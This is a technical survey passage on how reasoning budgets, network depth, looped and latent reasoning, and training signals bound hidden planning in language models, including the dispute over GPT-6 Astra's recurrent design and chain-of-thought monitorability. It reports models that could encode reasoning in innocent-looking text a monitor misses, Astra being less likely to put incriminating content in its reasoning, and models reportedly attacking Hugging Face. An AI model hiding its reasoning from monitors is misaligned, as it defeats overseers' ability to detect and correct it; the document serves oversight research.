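Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points under the strict threshold and 0.37 points under the looser one. Those averages include the questions on which the model reasoned as usual, which makes the loss look smaller. Relative to the questions on which it skipped reasoning, the net loss was about 1 in 100 and 1 in 17, respectively. That is still small, so on these questions the model would have written thousands of tokens that improved its accuracy little.

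When a model's reasoning is cut short, it may work out the answer only because the cut forces it to reply. Getting the same answer after truncation therefore doesn't show that the model had settled on it from the start and that the written reasoning had no effect. Xu and colleagues have evidence for this possibility. On almost all of their tasks, Qwen3-32B gave more correct answers when it had to reply directly than a probe could read from its activations at the start of its reasoning. At that point, the model had apparently not finished computing some answers that it could have given directly.

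A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the missing text may have contained a necessary step or the model may handle interrupted reasoning badly. Researchers can reduce this problem by training or prompting the model to answer from partial reasoning, which makes the cut less unusual for it.

### How far ahead a model looks while it reasons

A token budget removes reasoning if the model works out each step as it writes, but only the written record if the model has already worked out the whole argument internally. Xu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by reading the activations during the chain of thought.

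Their method, Tele-Lens, passes the activation at one token and one layer through a small trained network and then through the model's own output matrix. They trained separate versions to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They applied these to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks. They expected this training to make the second model show the most planning the tasks allow.

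On Parity, the probe could not predict the answer from either model's activations until the counting was over. With one digit left to count, it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. The written count and the last digit already determined the answer at that point, so looking one step ahead would have been enough to find it. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B.

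Another task, Cycle, produced the same pattern. The prompt lists connections that form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model has to determine whether two points are on the same ring. The answer appeared in the activations only after the model had written out a complete path or ring.

The probes for upcoming tokens also lost accuracy with distance. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. The probes predicted further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed format. Representing that another line of counting comes next is a kind of plan, but it doesn't include the result.

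A probe of the model's initial activations could seldom predict how long its reasoning would be. It did well on Parity, but Xu and colleagues noticed that longer sequences take longer to count, so the probe needed only the length of the prompt. On Cycle, the reasoning length depends on the path between the two points, so prompt length was not enough and the predictions were poor.

On common-sense and knowledge questions, by contrast, the activations often pointed to the right answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a "pattern-matching gist" rather than a plan, because it was less accurate than a direct answer. It could still concern a developer, because a vague early leaning towards one answer can influence everything the model writes afterwards, even if it doesn't contain the reasoning steps.

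These results fit the short horizons that other researchers found in small open models, but they have weaknesses. Each probe reads one position at a time, so it would miss a plan spread over several. Xu and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the reasoning. A model that is about to count also doesn't need the answer in advance. The flat line on Parity shows that the models didn't compute the answer early, and their near-random direct answers suggest that they couldn't have. On tasks that a model can do with or without written reasoning, a flat line would show only that the model didn't compute the answer early.

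For the models and tasks where the short planning horizon holds, the plan develops mainly in the written reasoning. Cutting that reasoning therefore removes part of the planning itself, and someone who reads the chain of thought can see the planning as it happens.

### Meaningless tokens can add computation

A developer might try to remove the reasoning but keep the tokens, for example by having the model write a row of dots before its answer. These dots are called filler tokens, and they can still help the model answer.

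Each filler token, such as a dot, gives the network another position at which to run all of its layers, and the pass that produces the answer can read the results from the cache. The dots carry none of those results back to the first layer, because they would be the same whatever the network had computed. Filler therefore lets the model do more separate work in parallel, but doesn't let it build a longer chain of dependent steps.

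In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that a small transformer could solve some problems only when dots came before its answer. In one task, it had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum is kept. A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three, and the network can check each group without knowing the result for any other. Learning to use the dots was hard and required training examples designed for that purpose.

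Ordinary language models did not benefit from filler text at first. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that newer models do benefit. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems, and 51% when a string of counting numbers came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect.

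A gain of six percentage points is modest, and much less than real reasoning would add on such problems. But as far as is known, nobody designed the model's training to use counting numbers, and the ability seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2025. Limiting meaningful reasoning therefore does not by itself limit computation. To hold computation fixed, a developer would have to count every token before the answer, including padding and repeated instructions in the prompt.

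Filler tokens also differ from hidden messages. Ward and colleagues mention that a model could learn to encode its reasoning in innocent-looking output. Its choice of words would then carry intermediate results back to the first layer, as an open chain of thought does. A monitor might see only polite introductory sentences, while the model got the full benefit of written reasoning. Ward and colleagues' no-CoT measurements don't include this possibility, which is another reason the measurements are a lower bound.

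### Where a token budget binds

A token budget limits a model when a task needs more dependent steps than the network can complete in its remaining passes and the network has learned no shortcut. Suppose a model has to start with 3, square it, add one, take the remainder after division by 17, and repeat. The sequence begins 3, 10, 16, 2, 5. Each number depends on the one before it, so extra positions for parallel work don't help much. With enough repetitions and numbers too large to memorise, the model has to write intermediate results or fail. Filler tokens helped with the search for three items that add up to zero because different combinations can be checked in parallel.

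Real tasks usually combine long chains of dependent steps with parts that a model can recall or do in parallel. Examples include proving a theorem, tracing a fault through a large program and working out how several people will respond to each other's moves. A tight budget for written reasoning should hurt performance most where an early result changes what the model has to do next, and least on common-sense questions, factual recall and choices that training has already made habitual.

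Even on tasks that need written steps, the usual length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how much it needs. The 7-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained wrote a little over 1,000 characters of reasoning per question, while Qwen3 wrote more than 10,000. The smaller model performed about as well overall, and did best on the three tasks that most clearly require step-by-step work. Cutting Qwen3's reasoning budget by 90% might therefore not stop such reasoning, because further training could fit the necessary steps into the remaining space.

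A larger model can also do as well with a smaller reasoning budget. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned less. A budget too small for one model to complete a task may therefore be enough for a larger successor.

Reducing the budget for written reasoning also makes oversight harder. OpenAI found that longer chains of thought made models easier to monitor, and that monitors did far worse when they could see only actions and final answers. A strict cap prevents a model from finishing tasks that require long serial reasoning. The model can still do tasks that it can manage without writing, but the cap removes the text in which a monitor might have detected that ability.

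## How network depth bounds hidden computation

A reasoning budget prevents a model from solving a task only when the task needs more dependent steps than the network can complete without writing out intermediate results. In a standard transformer, the number of layers limits how many such steps the network can complete, because only the chosen token returns to the first layer. Later positions can use hidden results, but only in higher layers than the ones that produced them. A chain of hidden steps in a 60-layer network therefore passes through at most 60 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000.

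In the rhyming experiments, for example, information about the coming rhyme reaches the line break at around layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers. The cache keeps this information while the model writes the next line, but only the upper layers can read it there. Limited depth therefore restricts how much computation can go into a plan before the model writes something down, but not how long the plan lasts.

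The token also brings the first layer only a small part of what the top layer computed. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the models discussed below, has a vocabulary of 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits. The top-layer activation that produces it consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total.

### Measuring depth in operations

The number of layers is a rough measure of this ceiling, because designers can draw layer boundaries in different places and some layers do more sequential work than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a finer measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent computation steps that doesn't pass through a readable intermediate, such as a text token.

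Circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, counts the steps that a computation must do in sequence. A circuit breaks a computation into gates that each do one simple operation on one or two numbers. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log2 n, rounded up.

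A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output shows how to count depth. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output unit multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3, which brings the total to 9.

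For a whole model, the definition is

opaque serial depth = the largest value, over all readable points, of the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes that point from earlier readable points

In a standard transformer, the tokens are the readable points, so the measure covers one forward pass. The circuit must also be reasonably sized, because otherwise a huge table listing the right output for every possible input could replace a deep computation with a shallow one.

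Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is too hard in general, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such circuits for Google's Gemma 3 models processing a text of T tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | Bound at the longest supported text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
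| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. In the 1B model, only four layers attend to the entire text, and each of them adds up T numbers twice in sequence, so doubling the text adds 8 to a depth of more than 4,000. For a standard transformer with L layers and activations of width D (the number of values in each activation vector), the depth grows as

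O(L (log T + log D))

Here O means "at most in proportion to", so depth grows at most linearly with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the text's length and the network's width.

### A worked case

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for estimating the depth of a standard transformer from three numbers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

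L is the number of layers, d the width, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has three sums over d numbers and one over 4d, which together add 4⌈log2 d⌉ + 2. A sum over all tokens adds ⌈log2 S⌉, and a sum within each attention head, typically over 128 numbers, adds 7. Shorter operations add the remaining 8.

Take a network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 = 2^13 and 131,072 = 2^17,

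depth ≈ 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The next table applies the formula to several changes, one at a time.

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Beam width cut from 10 to 1 | 5,160 |
| Text chain of thought lengthened from 100 to 10,000 tokens, within the same maximum text length | 5,160 |
| Maximum text length doubled | 5,220 |
| Width doubled | 5,400 |
| All 60 layers run twice for each token | 10,320 |
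| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as activations instead of text | about 5,160,000 |

Beam width doesn't appear in the formula because it changes only how many texts the program keeps. A longer chain of thought does give the model more serial computation. With 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, the chain of dependent steps can also reach about 5.16 million, but the model writes a token at least once every 5,160 steps, so a monitor can read 1,000 intermediate results. A model that passes activations forward can do the same amount of computation with nothing to read until the end.

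The same reasoning applies to longer-running systems. According to Sheffield and colleagues, hidden computation is still only as deep as one forward pass when a model summarises its earlier work in text, stores written memories or exchanges written messages with other models.

Depth figures are comparable only if researchers calculate them the same way. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 given for the same model in the earlier table. Their figure is lower because their gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several, and because they found more operations that can run in parallel. Their short formula gives a similar depth, 26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

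### When a token counts as readable

The calculation also depends on which intermediates count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate alone. The other is to look at what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people is likely to mean what it appears to mean, but heavy training for another purpose makes this less likely.

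Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a rule that a developer can apply before training. The rule requires that the model's outputs start out as imitations of media that people understand. The model must not gain new kinds of output, and its developer must not retrain it to treat the original kinds as a different type of data. Tokens invented for private reasoning break this rule, even though they are discrete symbols like words.

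Ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies a token under this rule, even if the written reasoning turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that developers can know a design's depth in advance. A low depth means the reasoning has to pass through tokens, but someone still has to check whether those tokens make sense.

### Loops and latent reasoning

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model and one of the looped transformers that Raschka describes, sends its activations through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again before it produces a token. Because the second pass has new inputs, the model does 44 layers of sequential computation with the weights of 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

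Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights. It can also reduce training computation. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka discusses, estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally well.

A 60-layer network run twice has about the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary 120-layer network, so looping doesn't necessarily make a model unusually deep. But some looped models let the operator choose the number of loops at run time. In one 3.5-billion-parameter research model, two layers come first, four repeat and two finish the pass. With 32 loops, a pass runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops it runs through 260. Beam width can also be set at run time, but the loop count changes what the network computes before each token.

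Sharing the cache between rounds can remove the limit on depth altogether. Looped models normally store separate keys and values for each round. If all rounds shared one set, the first round at a new position could read what the last round had computed at the previous position. Hidden results would then return to the bottom of the network without becoming a token, and depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues warn that this could happen in a shared-cache version of the 3.5-billion-parameter design. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache to save memory, but Raschka reports that the model performed worse.

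Latent reasoning passes intermediate results along as activations instead of text. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model's final activation becomes its next input directly, with no token in between. In the notation above, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth for T_cot such steps as

O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D))

so each extra step adds the depth of another full pass. In Gemma 3 1B, such a step would carry up to 18,432 bits back to the first layer, compared with 18 for a token.

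When a model passes activations forward, also writing readable text doesn't reduce the depth of its hidden computation. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, writes ordinary words but combines each new token with the final activation from the previous position, which creates an unreadable channel that runs the length of the text. If a model can read stored activations, process them further and write them back, its hidden computation has no depth limit unless someone limits how often it uses this memory. The Sokoban agent also has a hidden channel of this kind, because it carries its activations from one move to the next.

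Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per pass. At the past growth rate of training computation, about fivefold a year, depth would double every three to four years. No open-weight model that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000 on their measure. Looping a network twice therefore adds as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling, and 1,000 latent steps would add far more than any ordinary transformer has.

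### What limited depth can rule out

Complexity theory supports the idea that some planning needs many steps in sequence. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and each action brings a reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. The best total reward obtainable from state s with k steps left is

V_k(s) = max over actions a of [reward(s, a) + sum over next states s' of p(s' | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s')]

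The values for k steps depend on the values for k − 1 steps, so this method must go through the steps in order. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in such processes is among the hardest problems to parallelize.

The argument that shallow networks can't solve planning in Markov decision processes depends on a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NC. It states that some problems an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time have no polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If the conjecture is true, planning in Markov decision processes is one of these problems. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can be written as a circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If it has to answer immediately, it must therefore fail on some of the processes described in its prompt once they are large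 enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

The theorem doesn't specify where the failures begin. Suppose a process has 1,024 states and 16 actions. One round of the formula takes a depth of 1 for the multiplications, 10 for the sum over states, 1 to add the reward and 4 to find the best action, or 16 in all. A circuit with a depth of 5,160 can fit 322 rounds. A transformer can't arrange its operations as freely as a circuit can, and there is no evidence that one learns this procedure. But a depth of 5,160 doesn't by itself rule out a planning horizon of hundreds of steps.

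When every action has a certain result, the horizon can be much longer still. Let B_k(s, u) be the best reward for going from s to u in exactly k steps. Then

B_2k(s, u) = max over midpoints m of [B_k(s, m) + B_k(m, u)]

Each round doubles the horizon, so ten rounds extend it from one step to 1,024. With 1,024 states, each round has a depth of 11 sequential operations, for a total of 110. Each round also requires about a billion additions, so a network would need enormous width to do this. Even so, a long planning horizon can be computed with few sequential operations.

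Comparing many alternatives takes even less depth. Once a network has scores for 1,000 candidate continuations, it can find the best in 10 levels of pairwise comparison, and a million candidates take 20. Depth limits the length of each line of hidden reasoning, and width limits how many lines the network can process at once.

Learned shortcuts also need little depth. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method that teaches a model to do, in one forward pass, several reasoning steps it previously wrote out. The model gets better at tasks without written reasoning, but its opaque serial depth stays the same because the number of layers does not change. Amortised planning is a more extreme case, since the two-layer chess transformer completed many winning sequences.

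A deep network also doesn't necessarily use all its depth. Raschka reports that the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model's accuracy mostly stopped improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. School mathematics and programming benefited from more loops.

Some of the counted depth may also be irrelevant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, runs a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total, although the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

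The September 2026 LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a more basic objection from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments from limited depth, and they agreed that a bound has to be very low to be of much use. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post takes this to mean hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform far more than a few hundred operations in sequence.

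The calculation with 322 rounds supports Irving's point. A developer can't cite a depth of 5,160 as proof that a model is unable to plan something dangerous in one pass. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. A thousandfold increase in hidden depth is a warning even if nobody knows exactly what the added depth makes possible. Smaller increases may matter too. In experiments on open models described in the same post, the no-CoT time horizon doubled with about 1.3 times as many layers, though several other differences between the models could have contributed.

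### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the reported design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

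Several critics worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the technique and add more loops until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph is the network of operations that leads from input to output, so its depth is roughly the same quantity as opaque serial depth. Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

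If the statement is accurate, it rules out the most worrying designs. If GPT-4 had the same depth as the worked case, 5,160, Astra's depth would be at most 10,320, far below the 5.16 million of a model that takes 1,000 latent steps. As the LessWrong post argues, monitoring a 32-layer network that runs twice is no harder in principle than monitoring a 64-layer one.

The models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those models, a larger increase than over GPT-4. In the example, a predecessor with a depth of 3,440 and an Astra with a depth of 10,320 would fit both that estimate and Pachocki's statement.

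Pachocki's statement doesn't confirm that Astra loops. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that an ordinary network with more layers would fit the statement equally well. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would confirm looping. The LessWrong post attributes that detail to The Information's article instead, and the words it quotes from Pachocki don't mention loops. Sheffield and colleagues also attribute the claim to press reports. The LessWrong post's figure of three to four loops is a guess based on the depth statement.

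A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with some extra hidden computation before each token. Kahn also overstates how drastic the technique is by describing the final answer as the model's only output in natural language. OpenAI continues to monitor Astra's written reasoning.

OpenAI did confirm that Astra's written reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth, and the data and training section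 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of layers or loops.

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) listed three causes of the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without written reasoning. The list doesn't include architecture, but greater depth could contribute to the third effect because it lets a model do more computation before it writes.

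Outside researchers disagree about how much the architecture matters here. Raschka doubts that looping is the cause, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and need fewer tokens to correct them. Within the previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without the added depth.

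*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's concern that Astra could have a depth "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. Pachocki's figure doesn't address this possibility. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run the model at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would then perform better. He also asked whether Astra's abilities within one forward pass are above the earlier trend and whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in later models. The no-CoT results that Barlark later summarised suggest that Astra is above trend on at least one benchmark, but they don't identify the cause.

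Pachocki's statement also omits GPT-4's own depth, how depth was counted, how many loops there are, if any, and whether they share a cache. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way. They consider the greatest depth actually used the most important figure, but say it would also be informative to know the greatest depth at which a model could readily run and perform well. That second figure would answer much of Greenblatt's question about the dial.

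## What a restriction on planning has to act on

A developer who wants to limit a model's planning can act on five things. For each, the table shows what a limit restricts, what it leaves unrestricted and how someone could check that it holds.

| Target | What a limit bounds | What it leaves free | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding search | How many continuations the outside program compares | Everything the network computes in each pass | Inspect the decoding code and its logs |
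| Reasoning budget | How much intermediate work the model can write down and read back | Work that fits into the remaining passes, including parallel work on filler tokens | Count every token before the answer, and measure no-CoT performance |
| Network depth | The longest chain of hidden dependent steps | Parallel comparison, learned shortcuts and written reasoning | Calculate opaque serial depth, including any loops and latent steps |
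| Training signal | Which later losses or rewards shape an earlier computation or choice | Foresight that improves the present prediction, and foresight the model already has | Inspect the training code, then test the finished model |
| Internal representations | Plans that researchers can find and remove | Plans stored in another form, and amortised planning | Repeat behavioural tests of foresight after the removal |

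Limits on decoding, reasoning tokens and depth are fairly easy to check, because they concern program code, token counts and architecture. They restrict how much planning is possible without changing what the network has learned to do within those limits. Limits on the training signal and on internal representations act on the planning itself, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

### How later tokens shape earlier computation

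Next-token prediction can train a transformer to compute information at one position that helps it predict later tokens, even though each prediction is scored on a single token. The activations at each position produce the prediction for the next token and supply the keys and values that attention uses at later positions. When the network predicts a later token badly, the gradient passes back through attention, so the update also changes how the network computes at earlier positions.

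Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal accordingly. With L_i for the loss on the token predicted at position i,

signal for the computation at position i = effect on L_i + sum over later positions j of effect on L_j

If the training data includes the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, and the network gives "rabbit" too low a probability, part of the correction goes to the computation at the line break, a line earlier. Training a network to predict one token at a time can therefore teach it to prepare for tokens much further ahead.

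Monea and colleagues also tested whether the two jobs interfere with each other. Their modified transformer uses two positions per token, one to store information for later and one to make the prediction. With 1.7 billion parameters, it reached a loss of 2.390, compared with 2.458 for an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer needed 2.6 times as much training text to match it. A control with the extra position but no separation of the two jobs reached 2.410. About 70% of the gain therefore came from the extra computation, and the rest suggests that the two jobs compete.

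### Blocking the signal from later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked how much of the computation that helps a network at later positions is done specifically to prepare for them. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one position that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. The other is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

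They separated the two with myopic training, which treats the activations from earlier positions as fixed inputs. Later positions can still read those activations, but prediction errors there don't change how the network learns to compute them. In the formula above, the sum over later positions disappears and only the effect on L_i remains. The network can still leave breadcrumbs, but training no longer rewards pre-caching, so the drop in prediction quality measures how much pre-caching helped.

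Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the network receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

The network only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer network can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up the stored values in its second. If it hasn't stored the sines, it has to compute all ten in a single layer.

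| Probability p that the switch is on | Loss with myopic training | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by p to make the rows comparable. A network that always answered zero would score 1.26. When p is 1%, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), but the ordinary network still computed it, and probes could read it from the activations after the first layer. The myopic network seemed to attempt a crude computation of all ten sines at the last moment.

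The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text, and its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (perplexities of about 27 and 30). A version that couldn't read any earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which suggests that in a small model most of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs.

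Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues further trained models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size. These results may not carry over to current models, which are far larger. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, too short for a model to prepare for anything a page away.

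Myopic training reduced performance more on multiplication. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, GPT-2 was right 99% of the time with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. In another test, both numbers had up to five digits and were padded with zeros. Longer padding helped the ordinary model, which apparently used the zeros as filler tokens to do extra computation. For the myopic model, increasing the padded length from 5 to 10 digits lowered accuracy on the longest numbers from 39% to 5%. Myopic training may therefore prevent a model from using filler tokens this way, which a reasoning budget does not, but it also makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

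### What myopic training leaves in place

Myopic training removes only one of the ways a network comes to represent things it doesn't immediately need. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help.

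In a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the network's representation of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. The 95% intervals were 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, on the same scale. Blocking pre-caching would have left the larger contribution from circuit sharing in place.

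Some abilities do disappear under myopic training. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the network had to find which tokens most often followed the letter A. The first layer had to mark each token that came after an A, and the second had to count the marked tokens. The network had to make these marks while reading a run of random tokens, which the marks didn't help it predict. They helped only in the second part of the sequence, so myopically trained networks never learned the task.

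Myopic training discourages a network from storing work for later, but it can still teach the network to look ahead when the next token depends on what comes after it. A network that anticipates "accountant" predicts the "an" before it more accurately, so the loss at that position directly rewards the lookahead. Likewise, if a poet chose a line's last word before writing its first, anticipating the last word helps the network predict the first.

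### When ordinary training fails to teach a plan

Even when the signal from later tokens is intact, training may not produce the plan a task needs. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star-shaped graph problem that Trainin and colleagues also studied. From a list of the graph's connections, the network must write the path from the centre to a goal at the tip of one arm. Choosing the first node requires foresight, but it is easy to find by tracing the single path back from the goal.

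Language models learn by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token of a training text from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the graph problem, those earlier tokens reveal most of the answer. When the network sees the first node on the correct arm, it can find the second by looking up which connection leads outward from the first, and it can repeat this lookup at each node until the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

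The shortcut works for every node except the first, and it is so simple that the network learns it quickly. After that, the later nodes provide no useful training signal. The network has to learn the whole backward search from a single token, the first node, and getting part of the search right doesn't improve its prediction of that token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba network on up to 200,000 examples. All three fitted the training data perfectly but chose the right arm on new graphs no more often than chance, about 20% of the time with five arms. When given a randomly chosen first node, the networks almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

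Changing the training showed that the networks could solve the problem. Even small networks learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. In another version, the network had to predict every node from the graph alone, without the correct answer in its input. This task was often too hard to learn, but training succeeded on some of the easier graphs. In those cases, the network first learned the nodes nearest the goal, where a backward search would also start.

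The failure depends on the amount of data, since Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right networks learned the task from enough examples. It also depends on the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary training failed on four small versions of the problem, while training with an objective based on the order of later tokens gave perfect accuracy on the largest of them. But on a different path-finding task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found long planning horizons in models trained only to predict the next token.

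A developer therefore shouldn't rely on next-token training to keep a model from planning ahead. Reinforcement learning may also add pressure to plan, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" where it needed "an" has to continue from "a", whereas teacher forcing would supply the correct word.

### Training a model to look ahead internally

Noci and colleagues changed the training signal in the opposite direction. They trained a network to predict later tokens during extra computation steps on its own activations. Each step can use information from the others, so what the network computes about a later Sudoku cell can correct its answer for an earlier one.

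They compared this method with ordinary training and with adding dummy tokens, which gave the network extra positions but did not train it on later tokens. The networks in the table had two layers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which of two nodes a graph leads to (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
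| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

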